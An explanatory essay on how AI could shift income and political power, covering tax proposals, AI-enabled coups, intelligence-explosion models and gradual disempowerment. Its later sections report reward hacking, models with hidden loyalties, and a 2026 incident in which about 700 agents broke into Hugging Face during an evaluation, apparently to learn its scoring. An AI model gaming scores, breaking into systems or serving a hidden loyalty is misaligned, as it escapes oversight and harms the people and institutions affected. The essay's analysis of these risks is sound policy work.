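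His conclusion depends on AI being very productive. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which companies widely replace workers with AI but gain less from it, and capital is slow to expand. GDP then rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. The extreme scenario is not a forecast. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside economists who read a draft saw it more as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

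Even if Tabarrok is right about living standards, relative power could still shift. People compete for political influence, so it depends on how much each side can spend compared with the other. If workers and owners each spent 1 percent of their income on campaigns and lobbying, workers would outspend owners by 60 cents to 40 without AI. In the extreme scenario, workers' income would be unchanged, but owners would outspend them by 73 cents to 60.

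This comparison is crude, because many workers own some capital through pensions, and rich people get only one vote each. Some workers, such as electricians, would also gain leverage, because a strike would do more damage in an economy that was short of them. But that advantage might last only until robots could do their work, and the scenarios leave out rapid advances in robotics.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and B. N. Kausik see a similar danger, although they expect automation to raise average wages. They compare an economy with a low labor share to countries that depend on minerals, where monarchs or a few oligarchs often hold power. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its voters already had the power to claim the money.

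### Why might those who gain refuse to share?

In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Bell and Korinek warn that inequality and weak democracy could reinforce each other. As they explain in a summary for the Brookings Institution, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, and a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed up the cycle. They recommend stronger unions, public financing of campaigns and tighter limits on people moving between government and industry. These measures would be easier to adopt before the cycle begins, because afterwards they would need approval from politicians influenced by the elite.

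The historical evidence only partly supports this warning. Dorrell notes that unemployment in Germany was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. But about a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, and American democracy survived. Workers have also recently won limits on automation by withholding work that their employers still needed. Striking US dockworkers secured protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters won restrictions on the use of AI in scripts.

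A government that wanted to share the gains would need new sources of revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), proposes a sequence of taxes to replace that revenue. As labor's share of income falls, it recommends that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption, including spending on AI services. It advises against taxing robots and computing power at this stage, since that would discourage investment.

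Consumption taxes would fail in turn if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested most of what they earned, because humans would consume little of the output. Governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. If AI systems held $100 trillion of capital, a 4 percent tax would raise $4 trillion a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

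Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes would be best, but not who would have the power to impose them. The tax on AI capital would come when governments depended least on human workers, and so when ordinary people had the least leverage to demand it. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that, before then, governments buy shares in AI companies through public funds or spread ownership of those companies widely. This also has a political advantage, because citizens would already own part of the gains and would not have to ask for them later. But they would still depend on courts and governments to protect their property.

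The best reason to expect AI's gains to be shared is that sharing them could be cheap. In the extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers in full would still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today" and that they should "get ready to spend". An elite that feared unrest might willingly pay this compensation.

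Tabarrok offers precedents for paying quickly. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid compensation worth roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. But the British money went to the slaveowners, who had influence in Parliament, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. The British case suggests that governments can find large sums for groups with political power, which displaced workers might lack.

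Individual owners also have reason to resist even a cheap settlement, since each would prefer that others pay. They can lobby for an exemption or threaten to move capital abroad. The political science preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy investment in AI has already increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, or gaining control over the agencies that regulate it. Successful taxation could also increase the companies' influence because, as Dorrell points out, a government that paid its citizens out of big technology companies' profits might start listening to those companies more than to its voters.

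## Could a small group seize power suddenly, and what do economists say about it?

The economists mostly describe a shift that takes years, as income moves from workers to owners and political influence follows. Some AI safety researchers worry about an AI-enabled coup, which would be much faster. A small group would seize power illegitimately, relying on AI instead of human supporters.

### Coups without soldiers

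Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, because machines that can fight and administer would let a leader act without persuading anyone. They think the danger is greatest when AI systems obey one leader rather than the law, when someone has hidden a loyalty in systems that others trust, or when only a few people have access to the most capable models.

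*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes some ways a small group could seize power. An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state regardless of the law. An AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that helps build later models, passing the loyalty on until it reaches systems the military relies on. A group with a large enough lead in hacking might disable or take over many military systems at once.

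The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of undertakings that large have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince an AI workforce. Hadshar concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups, though this is less reassuring because everyone who has plotted a coup so far has needed human help. She also accepts that taking over one government would not give anyone control of the world.

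### Who would be most likely to do it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) tries to quantify the whole path from a first seizure of power to lasting control. He estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose civilization's long-run direction and nobody can remove them.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both happen would put the risk from these routes at 11 or 12 percent.

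Torges gave each route a probability range, such as 2 to 10 percent for an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and added up the midpoints. The ranges are based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. He also assumes that a country with such AI has about a 70 percent chance of gaining an edge large enough to dominate all the others. Halving that chance would make most of his routes half as likely. The total is therefore one informed person's opinion, and his ranking of the routes is more useful.

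By Torges's estimates, most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are the autocracy that catches up and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percent of the risk, because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and can stop them. Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about tech entrepreneurs who win over politicians, but by Torges's estimates the politicians are the greater danger. That complicates the case for any remedy that gives governments more control over AI.

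### Why might it happen quickly?

A group could hardly overpower everyone else if its rivals had equally good AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another. To overpower the rest, one of them would need to turn a small lead into a large one, and the usual explanation of how that could happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

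Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a simple model of this in 2019. In it, a machine's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = gA^φ, where g sets the initial speed and φ measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If φ is below 1, each improvement is harder to achieve than the last and the growth rate falls toward zero. If φ is 1, the growth rate is constant. If φ is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time.

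Suppose φ is 1.5 and capability starts at 1, initially growing at 20 percent a year. The first doubling takes about 2.9 years, the second 2.1 and the third 1.5, and the formula reaches infinity after ten years. A real machine's growth would accelerate only until it met some limit that the equation leaves out. If a rival follows the same equation but starts six months later, the leader is about 10 percent more capable at first. After nine years the leader is more than twice as capable, although the rival is still only six months behind.

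Korinek has developed a fuller version with Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Their 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, adds a second feedback loop. Better AI speeds up research on software and chips, and it also raises output, which pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In other words, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

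According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating 13 percent of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task in computing hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output heads for infinity within six years.

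These figures leave out bottlenecks. If people still have to do some essential tasks, each additional AI worker adds less output, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important, but show that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome them. Near the threshold for explosive growth, the explosion might take many decades. They call their result "a statement about possibility". Acemoglu's much lower growth estimate did not include gains from faster research.

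The first loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, has begun. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the company that autumn. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

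In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since the evidence so far covers about a year at one company. The evidence also doesn't show any company pulling ahead of its rivals. In September, OpenAI similarly reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

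### A loss of power that nobody plans

Torges's estimate excludes worlds in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves only step by step. They use the term for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Of the safety researchers' scenarios, this one is the closest to the economists' own.

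They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because these systems needed humans to take part. Once AI does the work better, companies and governments that keep human workers lose ground to those that don't. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would be growing richer and could spend the money to shape policy and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

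Owners of capital benefit in Korinek's scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to affect decision-makers too, so an owner who insisted on running her own company might lose out to one who left it to AI. Korinek and Lockwood would eventually rely on taxes from AI profits, but Kulveit and colleagues write that a state that lives on this revenue has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

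The word "only" makes their claim too strong. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, partly because those people vote. But no democracy has had to support most of its adults this way while depending on very few of them for revenue.

### Is superintelligence the wrong worry?

Acemoglu has twice told people to worry about something else. In a 2021 Washington Post article, he advised them to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and look at the harm AI was already doing, such as putting people out of work and helping China monitor the Uyghurs. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that present harm is no evidence against future harm. He compared Acemoglu's argument to saying that climate change cannot cause famine in 2100 because it is causing hurricanes now.

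Alexander also doubted that AI was already harming jobs. A paper Acemoglu co-wrote had found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI positions, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across occupations or industries.

Alexander is right about the logic. But the superintelligence he had in mind was a machine acting on its own, which he contrasted with people misusing technology, a problem "as old as dirt". An AI-enabled coup would combine the two, with people misusing a machine that no one else could match. Acemoglu's example of Chinese surveillance was closer to that than anything in the case for superintelligence that Alexander defended. Alexander's best point was about Acemoglu's remedy, oversight by society and government. He asked how that would restrain a surveillance state, where the government does the watching.

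By 2026 Acemoglu was making a new argument, in a Project Syndicate article and a series of questions on Twitter. He suspects that AI labs are building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Developers train models to do well on measures that cannot capture everything people want, so the models find unauthorized ways to score well. He compares the result to a house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. He proposes confining AI to safe uses and handling it more like a lab-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

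The economist Joshua Gans answered each question and collected the results in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). He replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, which safety researchers have feared all along. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine pursues making paperclips with enormous skill and ruins everything else.

A recent incident supports Gans. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. That goal fits Acemoglu's account of distortion well, but the coordinated break-in does not fit his image of a house of cards.

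Gans's other objection is that confining AI would leave experiments with it "in the hands of the few". He would rather deal with problems as they arise, and admits that he has a stake in an AI start-up that strict limits would probably rule out. Dealing with problems as they arise works when someone can still correct them, which might not be true after a coup. But his objection does reveal a weakness in Acemoglu's plan, because limits that bound the public but not the army would produce the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

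Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should follow, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. Gans agrees that somebody always chooses a model's objectives. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention. On this question, Acemoglu is much closer to people who worry about coups than his dismissal of superintelligence suggests.

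Korinek objects that a few executives are taking risks on behalf of everyone, though he now works for a company run by some of them. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $100 billion from a project with a 1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the gain. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and it still expects to profit.

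### Networkers and caretakers

Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, takes the threat to political institutions more seriously than Acemoglu's articles on superintelligence do. His *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts with a division that appeared during the covid-19 pandemic. People he calls networkers could work from home over the internet, while caretakers had to go out because they looked after people and things in a particular place.

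Motors replaced human muscle, and electric communication made human brains more useful over long distances. Far more people could then earn a living by handling information in large organizations, and Myerson thinks the educated middle class they formed may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this process, since a model can in principle learn any job that consists of receiving and sending digital information. Companies and government departments would spend less on administrators, and organizations could become larger while fewer people control them.

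Myerson's economic analysis supports the safety researchers' premise, because the officials who ignored Kapp's orders in 1920 were networkers. He proposes strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. This fits his analysis, since caretakers work locally and would keep their leverage longest. A town whose nurses, electricians and police officers answered to an elected council could still obstruct a ruler in the capital. It could do much less against a ruler with an automated army, and its leverage would shrink once robots could do the caretaking.

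Myerson would also tax AI to subsidize human education, because people may stop investing in skills that employers no longer pay extra for. He is willing to slow AI down a little to do this, whereas Korinek and Lockwood would leave computing power untaxed for now.

### Cameras and protests in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler comes from facial recognition in China, a much simpler technology than superintelligence. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest with records of almost 3 million government contracts to see what local authorities bought after a protest. Police bought more facial-recognition software in the following months.

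To test whether the cameras worked, they used the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Good protest weather increased unrest in places where the police had bought little facial recognition, and increased it less where they had bought a lot. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software afterward, including products for private customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

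Unlike the weather, the camera purchases were not random, so places that bought more cameras may have differed in other ways, such as having more police. News reports also miss protests that the authorities keep quiet. The cameras only identified people, and human officers still had to make the arrests, so the study shows that AI made repression more effective, but not that a ruler can do without helpers.

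Even so, it points to a gap in the economists' forecasts. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democratization, elites share power partly because repression is expensive and may fail, and AI could change both. Korinek's income scenarios leave out the police and the army. Tabarrok's arithmetic about a smaller share of a larger economy would be the same in a democracy and a dictatorship, but only in a democracy could workers object if the payments stopped.

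The coup scenarios also have gaps. Software can improve in weeks, but weapons and robots must be built in factories, where rivals may notice them. The plotters' AI would also have to obey an illegal order, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI will obey orders at all. Torges assumes that researchers have solved alignment, which removes this obstacle. Even then, developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful commands, and legislatures could require several officials to approve any major use of force.

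80,000 Hours notes that most people who hold power today would lose out if a rival took all of it, so many of them would have good reason to support such safeguards. It adds that audits could make it harder for anyone to train AI to serve private ends. But a head of government whom the safeguards were meant to restrain might be able to remove them.
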